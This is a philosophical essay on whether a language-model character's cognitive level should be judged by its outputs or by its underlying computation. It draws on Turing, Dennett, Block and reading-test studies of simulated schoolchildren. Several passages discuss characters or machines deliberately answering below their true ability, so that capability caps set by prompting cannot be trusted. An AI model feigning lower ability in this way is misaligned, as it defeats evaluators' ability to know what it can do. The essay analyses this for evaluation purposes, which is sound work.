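# Judging a Simulated Character's Cognitive Level: By What It Does or By How It Is Computed

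## What it means to ask how intelligent a simulated character is

A simulated character is a person or assistant whose words come from a large language model. The assistant in a chatbot is the familiar example, but researchers also have models answer as survey respondents, counselling clients and schoolchildren, partly because real ones cost more to recruit. Such a character often seems about as able as some kind of person, so it is natural to call it as clever as a graduate student, say, or as slow as a child. That description could refer to the character's answers or to the process that produces them. In people, the two usually suggest the same level of ability, so we rarely have to choose between them when we talk about intelligence. With language models they can suggest different levels, and philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about which should count.

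### The predictor and the character

Developers make a large language model by training a neural network to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the trained network as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of each token that might follow a given sequence of tokens. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats the process with the longer sequence.

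Predicting text well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a network needs some grasp of long multiplication. But the most likely continuation is not always the right answer. Suppose the document is a story about a boy who always forgets to shift the second row of his working one place to the left. He adds 2,776 and 694 instead of 2,776 and 6,940. The next number in the story is then probably 3,470, so a good predictor will favour it over the correct answer, 9,716.

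In the simplest recipe for making a model write as a character, which Shanahan and colleagues describe, a designer starts the conversation with a short text that introduces a speaker and shows some sample dialogue. A program then alternates between the user's words and the model's continuations. The most plausible continuation is whatever a person of that description would say next. On their account, the model maintains a range of characters that fit the text so far, rather than one fully specified person, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on. A prompt that describes a ten-year-old fits both strong and weak readers, so it doesn't necessarily determine one level of ability.

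Companies then adjust the network in a stage called post-training, so that one character, the Assistant, gives more helpful and accurate answers. The persona selection model is the hypothesis that this stage mostly selects and refines a character the network had already learned to write. *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary of the same work by the AI company Anthropic, compares such characters to Hamlet, whose beliefs and goals readers can sensibly discuss although he is not real.

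A question about ability can refer to either the predictor, which is the language model itself, or the character, which is the person or assistant whose words the model writes. Many papers call the character a persona or a simulacrum. The predictor and the character can differ a great deal in ability. The blog Astral Codex Ten retells a story from before ChatGPT in which a user asked a model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. The same network wrote both answers, and only the character had changed. This is one anecdote about an old model, but the same logic applies to any predictor that can write more than one kind of person.

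Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulating system has at least the combined capacities of all the characters it can produce. So if a character works out the answer to a hard problem, the system was able to work it out, but we can infer very little about the system from a character's failure.

Characters modelled on people are also limited in how capable they can be. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, apart from gains in speed and consistency. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) sets a somewhat higher limit. A predictor could write people more capable than any in its training data if the text makes such a person likely, but by predicting humans it still cannot produce more than some conceivable human could. These limits apply to the characters it writes, not to what the predictor could do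 if the text called for something else.

### A pupil of ten

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared six language models with Norwegian primary school pupils on a reading test. In total, 2,359 pupils in grades four to six answered questions about short texts from a pool of 750, and the six models answered the same questions. The prompt told each model that it was simulating a Norwegian fifth-grader, asked it to answer as a typical pupil of 10 or 11 would, and added that the pupil might not always be right. The simulated pupils averaged between 96% and 99% correct, compared with 69% for the real pupils in the comparison group.

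On this test, then, the character was called a ten-year-old but did not perform like one. Suppose a better prompt or a different design lowered the simulated pupil's score to 69%, with mistakes on the questions that real children get wrong. Someone looking at the answer sheets will be inclined to say that the character now reads at the level of a ten-year-old, but someone who knows that the same network gets nearly everything right under another prompt may hesitate.

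### What "level" measures

A cognitive level is how well something performs across a stated range of mental tasks, compared with a reference group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for tracking artificial general intelligence, describes a way to measure this. Evaluators test a system on tasks that cover ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition, and give the same tasks under the same conditions to a large sample of people. For each faculty, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. The resulting profile can be very uneven, with the system above nearly everyone in one faculty and below the median in another.

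"Human-level" on its own leaves out both the tasks and the people. The people vary more than one might expect between proposals. Burnell and colleagues would use a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at a "well-educated adult" and gives equal weight to ten ability areas from a long-established psychological theory of intelligence. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to compare with the whole population of the world. They grade a question's difficulty as

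L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly and B is a base that they estimate separately for each ability. With B = 10, a question that one person in ten can answer sits at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer sits at level 2. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so they ask a language model to extrapolate p from the people who did take the test, and the scale can be no better than that extrapolation. Still, the choice of group clearly matters. A character that matches the median adult with a secondary education would probably beat most of humanity on anything that depends on schooling.

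The choice of tasks matters as much. Romero and colleagues collect contradictory reports from around 2025. On a set of PhD-level science questions, experts in the field averaged about 70% and the best models 85–88%. On tests where a model had to act as an agent, the best systems reached only 50–70% of human performance. Depending on the test, one could conclude that AI was above or below human level.

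The complete claim about the simulated pupil who scores 69% would therefore be that it does as well on these questions as the average Norwegian child in grades four to six. This doesn't establish how well the character would do at arithmetic, or how it would compare with ten-year-olds elsewhere.

Asking about a character's cognitive level also requires specifying what has that level. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a deployed system as a whole, including tools and other components, because its parts are hard to separate and testing the model alone would not show how the system performs in use. If the prompt counts as part of the system, one network gets two profiles, a low one as the pupil and a high one as the Assistant. This is an acceptable way to record the results, but the pupil's low profile does not measure the network.

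### Two ways for output and mechanism to come apart

Burnell and colleagues say explicitly that their scheme covers what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. So two systems with the same profile may work quite differently inside.

A system's mechanism can be less capable than its output suggests. A machine that contains only a stored list of answers, with "9,716" next to "347 × 28", would get that calculation right but could not answer 348 × 28. Similarly, a list of answers to all 750 reading questions, with the right proportion of them wrong, would reproduce the average child's score exactly, even though the machine that held it could not read a sentence. Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping test questions private for this kind of reason, since a system that has already seen the solutions can score well without the ability being tested. Balog and Bakken have made their texts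 and questions public, so the caution will apply to later models that take their test.

Milder forms occur in practice. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in written text. An examiner who used only lists of 30 letters would have credited the model with an ability to count that it largely lacked.

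The mechanism can also be more sophisticated than the output suggests, as when an able actor plays someone slow. One prompt in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) tells the model to play an average student in a given grade and first consider whether such a student would probably get the question right. If so, the model should answer correctly. If not, it should give the wrong answer that such a student would most likely pick. A model that follows these steps produces a student's answer through reasoning closer to a teacher's.

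*HACHIMI-II* (2026), a system for simulating learners, relies on the same idea. Asking a model to act as a weak student requires it to suppress knowledge it has, whereas asking it to predict a particular student's next step uses that knowledge, on the argument that a model must know the correct solution to judge where the student will depart from it. This seems too strong as a general rule. For the boy who forgets to shift the row, a model could run the faulty procedure and get 3,470 without ever computing 9,716. Nobody can tell from the number 3,470 which of these a given model did.

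The same doubt applies to mistakes in general. Marks and colleagues imagine a fictional character who states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have known better and wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known the right temperature, or may have had some other purpose, such as sending a coded message. When an AI assistant miscounts the letter r in "strawberry", they think the second explanation is the likely one, meaning that the network itself does not have the right number. Ku and colleagues draw on an old distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, the behaviour an observer sees.

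The distinction gives two kinds of limit for a character that stays at a modest level. The limit is output-only if the predictor computing the character's answers could do better, and built-in if the computation that produces them lacks what it would need to do better. The stage directions above are meant to produce an output-only limit. A real ten-year-old has a built-in limit, at least until the child grows up.

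### Marr's three levels

The usual terms for sorting out such cases come from the neuroscientist David Marr. In his book on vision, Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because shoppers expect a bill to meet certain conditions, which together define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price.

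The middle level is the procedure and the way the device represents what it works on. A cash register typically uses decimal digits, adds the rightmost column first and carries. A machine that worked in binary would compute the same sums by different steps. The bottom level is the physical material. In Marr's example, a child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as the cash register, but the child uses nerve tissue and the register uses wires and transistors.

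Ku and colleagues apply Marr's scheme to language models. The top level is the training objective, predicting the next token. The middle level is the representations and processes the network has learned, and the bottom level is its artificial neurons and the connections between them. Marr called the top level "computational", which can be confusing because the question of how a character's answers are computed belongs to the middle level.

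*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, equates Marr's top level with behaviour and his middle level with information processing. The mapping is useful, but it leaves out half of Marr's top level, because a record of inputs and outputs does not show why a device computes what it does. For example, a child's task in an exam is to answer the question, while the task of a predictor simulating that child is to continue a document in which a child answers it. Even if their answers were identical, the two would differ at Marr's top level, regardless of the procedure each used.

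The question matters for AI safety because it bears on the claim that a capped character, one supposed never to perform above a stated human level, is no more dangerous than a person of that level. Whether such a character really has a human level depends on the standard used. The behavioural standard assigns it the level its outputs show. The mechanistic standard requires that a humanlike process produce those outputs. Functionalism, which defines mental states by their causes and effects, requires the same causal organisation as a human mind, in any material.

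## The view that matching human behaviour is enough

Teachers and employers nearly always judge ability by performance. A teacher doesn't scan a child's brain to decide how well the child reads. People who hold the behavioural standard would judge a machine, or a character that a machine writes, in the same way. They would say it reads as well as a ten-year-old if its answers are as good as a ten-year-old's.

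### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began by asking whether machines can think. Turing considered it absurd to settle this by how people use the word "think", since that would amount to an opinion poll, and quickly replaced the question with one about a game. An interrogator in a separate room puts typed questions to a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before.

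Typing hides voice and appearance, so the game compares only intellectual abilities, and the questions can be about almost anything. Turing also addressed the suspicion that a machine might merely be reciting. A machine that played back a recording could not cope for long with follow-up questions, which oral examiners already use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks why a sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day, and the witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

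Turing claimed less for the imitation game than people often suppose. A machine that thinks very differently from us might play badly, so failing the test proves little. Turing called this a very strong objection, and replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine does play well.

However, the game sets a lower limit on a machine's ability but no upper limit. In another sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is wrong by 100. Turing expected critics to say that perfect arithmetic would give a machine away, and answered that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. A machine that passes as an ordinary person can therefore do what an ordinary person does in a typed conversation, and may be able to do much more. This matters a lot to someone who wants assurance that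 a character is no cleverer than a child, though it hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether the machine thinks.

### Dennett's intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) offers a theory of why behaviour might be enough. It describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's material and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do, which is how we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without having to open it. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. On Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense.

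Dennett considers the objection that this view is too generous, since it could count a lectern as an agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He replies that interpreting the lectern this way predicts nothing we didn't already know. Assuming that a chess computer wants to win and can see threats, however, cuts a long list of legal moves down to a handful. We can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works on a given system is an objective fact.

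Dennett wrote about beliefs and desires, but his method extends fairly naturally to levels of ability. An interpreter begins by assuming perfect rationality and then revises downwards as the behaviour requires. A system's cognitive level could be the amount of revision that gives the best predictions. Suppose we predict that a simulated pupil will find facts that a text states outright but miss those it only implies. If the predictions keep coming true, we have reason to call the pupil a weak reader, and a follower of Dennett would say that being a weak reader consists only in being reliably predictable in this way.

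The inside of a system still matters to Dennett, because what the system does limits how it could work. Almost any simple device could have a thermostat's few beliefs, but few kinds of system could produce behaviour as varied as ours. Dennett thinks it is beyond serious doubt that human behaviour follows the pattern of belief and desire. A separate claim is that the brain contains a matching pattern, with an internal state for each belief. He expected some version of this to prove correct, but treated it as an open empirical question. Someone can therefore attribute beliefs to a simulated character without first finding them in the network.

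This view runs into difficulty when two interpretations fit the same behaviour. We can treat the simulated pupil as a child who misses implications or as a capable system that aims to answer like such a child. Both interpretations predict the same answers while the pupil stays in role. Dennett allows that rival interpretations can be equally good, and that one real pattern does not exclude another. The two would predict different answers if a user gave the pupil a reason to do better, since only the capable system could improve at once. So even on this view, the answers already collected may not be enough to determine the pupil's level.

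### Intelligence as success at goals

AI researchers have their own version of the behavioural standard. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still includes this among the definitions it examines. The formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

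Here π is the agent, treated as a rule that determines its next action from everything that has happened so far. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more.

The formula does not describe how an agent arrives at its actions, so two agents that would always act alike get the same score, even if only one of them works as a person does. Legg and Hutter also deliberately leave limits on time and memory out of the definition, so an agent does not score higher for using less of either.

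The universal intelligence measure is better suited than Turing's game to describing cognitive levels because it measures intelligence by degree. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), it covers everything from the simplest reactive agents to a theoretically optimal one, but it is only a theoretical definition and cannot be applied directly to real agents.

It is also less lenient towards the simulated pupil than one might expect, because the range of environments includes some in which a user tells the pupil to stop pretending and rewards correct answers. A system that would do better in those environments gets credit for it. The score also depends on what each environment rewards. A child's mistakes score low in an environment that rewards correct answers and high in one that rewards a convincing imitation of a child.

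### The mimicry trap

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro gives a combative recent defence of judging by performance. The trap is a pattern of argument in which a critic concedes that a system performs well, then shifts from what it does to what it is and dismisses the performance as imitation. The system must now prove that it has some inner quality, though the critic never says what would prove it. Gilestro's main historical case is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet in eighteenth-century Boston. Eighteen prominent citizens examined her and confirmed that she had written her poems, but Thomas Jefferson still dismissed her work as imitation. Gilestro says explicitly that the moral situations are not comparable, and compares only the reasoning, which no performance could have refuted.

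We call octopuses and crows intelligent because they solve new problems, and nobody demands that they first show a humanlike process. Octopuses separated from our lineage more than 600 million years ago, and much of their nervous system is in their arms. Crows lack the layered cortex of mammals. Gilestro argues that we should accept the same kind of evidence, solving new problems, from a machine.

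Gilestro also accuses critics of changing the criterion each time a machine meets it. Critics treated chess as a mark of intelligence until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then they called it calculation. They responded similarly to Go, professional examinations and the Turing test. Gilestro offers a checklist for spotting such arguments, which includes the questions of what evidence would change the critic's mind and whether the critic would apply the same standard to people.

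The charge is fair against anyone who cannot answer those questions, but dropping a criterion isn't always cheating. Chess looked like a good test of general intelligence because strong human players can also do many other things. Deep Blue showed that a machine could win at chess and do almost nothing else, which was a good reason to drop the test. The charge also doesn't apply to a critic who states in advance that a match must extend to unfamiliar problems and then accepts the result. Gilestro agrees that generalisation is the right thing to test when someone objects that a system gets right answers for the wrong reasons, but adds that human experts often cannot state their reasons either. An experienced doctor, for example, may recognise a disease by its resemblance to past cases.

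Gilestro's own evidence goes beyond behaviour. To rebut the idea that language models only stitch words together, Gilestro cites a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers looked inside the network and found that it had formed a representation of the board. They would not have needed to look inside if performance were enough to settle the matter.

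The animal comparison also doesn't fully support the behavioural standard. It shows that a creature can be intelligent without a human mechanism, but not that an octopus has the cognitive level of a three-year-old if it opens a jar as fast as one. Gilestro is also arguing against people who deny that good performance reflects ability, whereas the concern with a simulated pupil is that poor performance may conceal ability.

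### What "simulator" means

Writers on AI safety often call the predictor a simulator. The term can suggest that a character has a humanlike mechanism, so that when the network simulates a ten-year-old, something inside it might work through a child's thoughts step by step. Some critics object to the term for this reason, because a network whose strengths differ so much from ours would probably find other ways to predict what people write.

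On the more modest reading, the term implies almost nothing about how the network works internally. Defenders of this reading compare the predictor to a law of physics, which takes the present state of a system and gives the next one. The simulation is the growing text, in which a child may appear, speak and disappear. Each added token is one step of the simulation, however the network computes it. Some people say that the model simulates a person but does not emulate one, using "emulate" to mean copying the internal process.

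This reading makes the term easier to defend but less informative. Under it, "the model is simulating a ten-year-old" means that the text develops roughly as it would if a ten-year-old were writing. That is no reason to think the computation lacks anything an adult has, so it cannot show that the character's limit is built in.

### Three strengths of match

The claim that a character's behaviour matches a child's can have three scopes. An observed match covers the inputs that examiners have tried (T), a match within a kind covers all inputs of that kind (K), and an unrestricted match covers every possible input, including long conversations (X). T is a small part of K, and K is a small part of X. For a claim about cognitive level, answers match if they are as good as the reference group's and no better, even if the wording differs.

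Matching behaviour is easy to test for, and models have already achieved it in Turing's setting. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran five-minute games with 284 participants, in which an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at once. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 played a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. When it was told only to seem human, they picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so they were not simply guessing.

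The interrogators' questions limit what the result can show. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They explained their verdicts mostly by style and the flow of the conversation. Some of their most accurate verdicts relied on a witness not knowing something, so a model has to feign ignorance to do well. The games measured how well a character could pass for a person in a short chat, which had rather little to do with its cognitive level.

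A failure to notice a difference may also be the judge's fault. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish outputs that really are alike from outputs that differ in ways the judge misses. They asked people and GPT-5 about the characters' thoughts in short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Judges then saw one human and one machine answer and had to tell them apart. On d′, a measure of discrimination that is 0 for guesswork, human judges scored 0.77 when looking for the machine's answer and 0.27 when looking for the human's. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks when it was the judge. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors sorted the answers with 92.5% accuracy.

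So a better judge could have found most of the difference. But typing errors and punctuation are weak evidence of how well someone understands a story, and two answers can be easy to tell apart and equally good. An examiner interested in cognitive level would learn more from comparing scores and mistakes than from asking judges which answer is human.

Matching human behaviour across a whole kind of question is closer to what we normally mean by an ability. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter describe intelligence as dealing with possibilities that nobody can wholly anticipate, so success on a fixed list of questions is not enough. Examiners can test for a match across the whole kind by drawing new questions from it at random, and the results support that claim within the usual statistical limits. Deciding which questions belong to the same kind is harder. For example,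 GPT-4's letter counting looked like one ability until someone tried lists of 29 letters as well as lists of 30.

No test can establish an unrestricted match, because there are too many possible conversations to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and a conversation can be much longer. Some contain bribes, threats, clever hints or weeks of patient teaching. A claim about all of them must be inferred from what produces the answers. We make such inferences about children with some confidence. We know a good deal about how they learn, so we know that no reward will get an ordinary ten-year-old to solve a differential equation this afternoon. Prompting a capable model to act like a ten-year-old gives no comparable assurance that it won't solve one.

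### Evidence of a level, or the level itself

An opponent can accept all this and still object that behaviour is only evidence of cognitive level. Dennett describes a view on which having a belief is like having a virus. It is an internal fact, though observers can make good guesses about it from the symptoms. Cognitive level might be similar. If an adult deliberately scores 69% on the Norwegian reading test, the answer sheet matches a child's, but the adult still has an adult's reading ability.

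Gilestro is inconsistent on this point. In one passage, Gilestro calls behaviour evidence, not proof, which an opponent of the view can accept. Gilestro later claims that understanding is a functional capacity with nothing hidden behind its manifestations, and only this claim makes behaviour the standard.

The best reply for the behavioural side is that the adult does behave differently from the child, though not on that test. The adult would score higher if offered money for correct answers. Turing gives a similar example, in which a wheel clicks round through three positions, one each second, and a lamp lights in only one of them. The two dark positions look identical, but anyone who waits a second or two can tell which one the wheel was in. If an outside lever stops the wheel, the dark positions keep looking the same until the lever is released. On this reply, a system's level consists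 in everything it would do, including what it would do if someone released the lever. Answers on a particular test are evidence of that larger pattern.

In *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, a theory of how AI assistants might become part of their users' thinking, Zhimin Zhao (2026) gives a more general reply to critics who say that real cognition contains something the imitation lacks. Zhao argues that any such ingredient either eventually affects behaviour or plays no functional role.

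The first half of this dilemma seems wrong as it stands. A cash register can work in decimal or binary, and this affects how it produces each total, even though you can't tell from the totals which it used. But if both kinds always give the right total, nobody would say that one is better at adding. So the reply works fairly well for level, which concerns how well a system performs, but fails as an argument that the two processes are alike. Block's imaginary machine that looks up every response in a table and Yudkowsky's argument about actors are stronger objections, and both belong with the case for the mechanistic standard.

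The reply makes level depend on an unrestricted match with human behaviour, including in cases nobody has tried. Even someone who holds this form of the behavioural standard will therefore often have to study the mechanism for evidence of what the system would do in those cases. Zhimin Zhao's own test of equivalence already requires not only matching outputs but also good performance on new inputs and an internal structure that corresponds to the subject matter. A system that matched a person on trained tasks but failed on related ones that the person found easy would count against the theory.

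### What this implies for the pupil

The simulated fifth-graders that got nearly everything right did not read at a fifth-grader's level by any version of the behavioural standard, under which the label in the prompt is irrelevant.

An improved pupil that scored 69%, with a child's pattern of mistakes, would have an observed match. It would make no difference whether the model planned the mistakes, as Turing's machine does, or could not avoid them. If the pupil kept performing the same way on new questions, its users could reasonably say that it reads at that level on questions of this type. That is probably enough for a trainee teacher who wants to practise on realistic answers.

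A claim that the pupil cannot do better is much harder to support. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a character's success reveals more than its failure, and the pupil might have got a missed question right if someone had asked it differently. Observed successes can therefore support the claim that the pupil is at least as able as a child, but the claim that it is no more able has to hold however the questions are asked.

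The claim that a simulated pupil is capped at a child's level is testable only if we count every answer that a conversation beginning with the pupil could lead to. Suppose that, halfway through the conversation, a user announces that the exercise is over and the model starts answering everything correctly. If a defender attributes those answers to the Assistant because they are too clever for the pupil, the pupil stays at a child's level by definition, and the user can't use that level to predict what the next message may contain. Once those answers are counted, a low score obtained by prompting gives very little reason to call the pupil capped.

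## The view that the computation must be humanlike

Anyone who wants to know whether a simulated pupil could do better will eventually ask how it gets its answers. The behavioural standard treats the pupil's method only as a source of evidence, while the mechanistic standard makes it part of what having a child's cognitive level means.

A philosopher, a writer on AI risk and a start-up company have each given reasons to look beyond answers to the process that produces them. They had different targets, and only the company asked for a process that resembles a human one.

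### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing behind it. On his view, two systems could behave alike in every possible situation, yet one could have no intelligence at all.

Block first strengthens the behaviourist view he wants to refute. Turing's game relies on judges, and even a very simple program can fool a judge for a while, so Block drops the judge and grants, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without one. In this version of behaviourism, intelligence is the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. He says "capacity" because a clever person who has reasons to act stupid can still answer well. The definition therefore counts an adult who plays a slow child as intelligent. To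 refute it, Block needs a system that can always answer well and still isn't intelligent.

Block starts from the set of all strings of sentences that a typist could type in an hour, which is enormous but finite. A large, well-funded team picks out every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party makes sense. To make the replies convincing, the team models them on a specific person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. A simple machine stores the list. When a user types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. After the user types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

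Block's machine stores a sensible reply to anything a user can type within an hour, so it never works anything out. Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of it.

Our ordinary idea of intelligence already allows facts about method to overturn a judgment based on performance. Block illustrates this with Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Nobody who knows the method credits Jones with the chess. Block uses the example to answer the possible objection that he is giving "intelligent" a new meaning.

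Block adds in a footnote, however, that a machine with the same tape would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, with no programmers to copy from, because its processing would be equally elementary. So the problem is less that the machine copies than that its processing lacks a certain "richness." Block admits that he can't say much about what this richness is, but he doesn't think a counterexample needs an account of it. Similarly, a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive would be wrong even if we had no better definition.

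Ben-Yami disagrees in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, makes it unintelligent. If that is right, a behaviourist can call the machine unintelligent without giving up behaviourism. But it is hard to find behaviour that shows the machine lacks intelligence. Ignorance of today's news doesn't show this, because an intelligent person may not have heard the news either, and the team could write replies for a character who, like Robinson Crusoe, has been cut off from the world for the last twenty-five years.

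It seems more promising to object that the machine would fail in the sixty-first minute, when its recorded replies run out. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. A person would stop for reasons unrelated to understanding the conversation, but explaining that difference requires us to distinguish a person's understanding from their memory, motivation and lifespan. We then have to talk about mechanisms, and Block wanted the behaviourist to admit that this is necessary.

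### The level of a look-up table

Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason, and explicitly sets aside the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. His toaster remark therefore means that the machine doesn't think, not that it belongs at the bottom of a scale of cognitive levels. The remark leaves open how to grade the machine's performance.

An examiner who gave the machine a set of typed tests would get Aunt Bertha's scores. If the team had written the replies as a ten-year-old would, the examiner would get a ten-year-old's scores. That machine would have a child's level if "level" describes performance, and no level if it describes thinking. We don't need to decide which of these senses gives its real level, provided we say which one we mean.

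The ten-year-old's table is also an awkward case for anyone who wants a humanlike process as a guarantee against surprises. A user could offer it money for correct answers, announce that the exercise is over, or spend fifty minutes teaching it algebra, and it would still return whatever the team thought a child would type. If the team stored only a child's replies, the limit is built in, because the table contains no hidden system that reads better than a child.

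A lookup table doesn't think at all, but it stays at a fifth-grader's level more reliably than a capable language model instructed to act like a fifth-grader. Under the mechanistic standard, the table doesn't count as a ten-year-old reader, which is correct if the question is whether anything in it reads. But that standard doesn't help us judge whether the table might suddenly solve a differential equation.

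Block doesn't think that an intelligent system must work as we do, either. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. Perhaps one species reasons directly with sentences of its ordinary language, while the other first translates them into a notation that makes their logical form explicit. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from this that Martians aren't intelligent. He claims only that at least one kind of processing disqualifies a system. A language model could work as differently from us as the Martians do and still count as intelligent. His argument counts against the behavioural standard as a theory of thinking, but it is far from establishing the mechanistic standard.

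### Why nobody could build the table

Block works out the size of the table himself. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Suppose that 10^15 of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences. The number of possible strings is then

(10^15)^100 = 10^1,500

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe.

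Block's main reply is that it doesn't matter whether anyone could build the machine. The definition he is attacking is a claim about what intelligence is, so one conceivable counterexample refutes it. He also looks for ways to make the machine smaller. A branching tree with a single reply to each remark avoids much duplication. The conversation could be in Basic English, a simplified form of the language with only 850 words. Real people get bored, misread things and complain about the test, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a few trees and some tricks like ELIZA's. Block concedes that these measures only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

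The lookup-table example refutes the definition, but it mostly isn't a reason to worry about actual characters, because no language model has room for anything like such a table. If a character keeps up a sensible conversation that nobody has had before, the model must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. In this case, good behaviour on new material is strong evidence about the mechanism, as Turing hoped when he compared his game to an oral examination.

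Some AI researchers would prefer to include this practical point in the definition of intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, held that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search. One could then define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids this explosion. Block points out that anyone who accepts this definition concedes his case, because it puts a condition on the internal process.

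Block also describes machines that would meet the condition. One stores the position and velocity of every particle in your body and calculates how they will move, including the particles in your fingers as you type. For a longer conversation, it only has to solve the same equations more times. A less far-fetched machine is a robot that contains a complete psychological theory of you. When someone asks the robot to name its favourite philosopher, it deduces from the theory that you would say "Heraclitus", and says that. He thinks the robot simulates your thinking without thinking your thoughts. He admits that his argument here is incomplete and that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate.

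The robot resembles a language model much more closely than the table does, since the robot and the model both produce someone's words by working out what that person would say. The comparison with a toaster no longer seems apt, because deducing a person's replies from a theory of their mind would take a great deal of reasoning, even if none of it is that person's reasoning. The robot might have more ability than its answers suggest, whereas we worried that the table had less.

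### The actress who knows your mistakes

Yudkowsky discusses that possibility in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). GPTs are the language models behind ChatGPT. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought a system trained on human writing could never become smarter than the humans who wrote it.

His simplest example is a person who makes up nonsense words: "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." This takes no particular skill, since any word the person types is a human's word. The predictor has a harder job. During training, a program penalises it according to the probability p that it gave to the word that actually came next. In bits, the penalty is

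loss = −log₂ p

Suppose that "mongo" is a single token in a vocabulary of 50,000. A predictor with no information about the next token gives every token the same probability, so its loss on "mongo" is about 15.6 bits. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has read the speaker's entire social media history and can give "mongo" a probability of 20%, which would reduce the loss to about 2.3 bits. To do this, the mind must know things about the speaker that the speaker never had to think about. Yudkowsky says that GPTs had not reached this level.

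The same asymmetry appears wherever a text gives the result of a process before its ingredients. Someone listing products and their prime factors can choose 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8,633, 89, 97". A predictor reads from left to right, so after 8,633 it has to find the factors. This is easy with small numbers, but with very large ones it is far harder than the multiplication the author did. A predictor also has to anticipate the results in scientific papers, which the researchers only had to observe. And a writer may spend an hour on a rap battle that the model must produce token by token, with a fixed number of computing steps for each.

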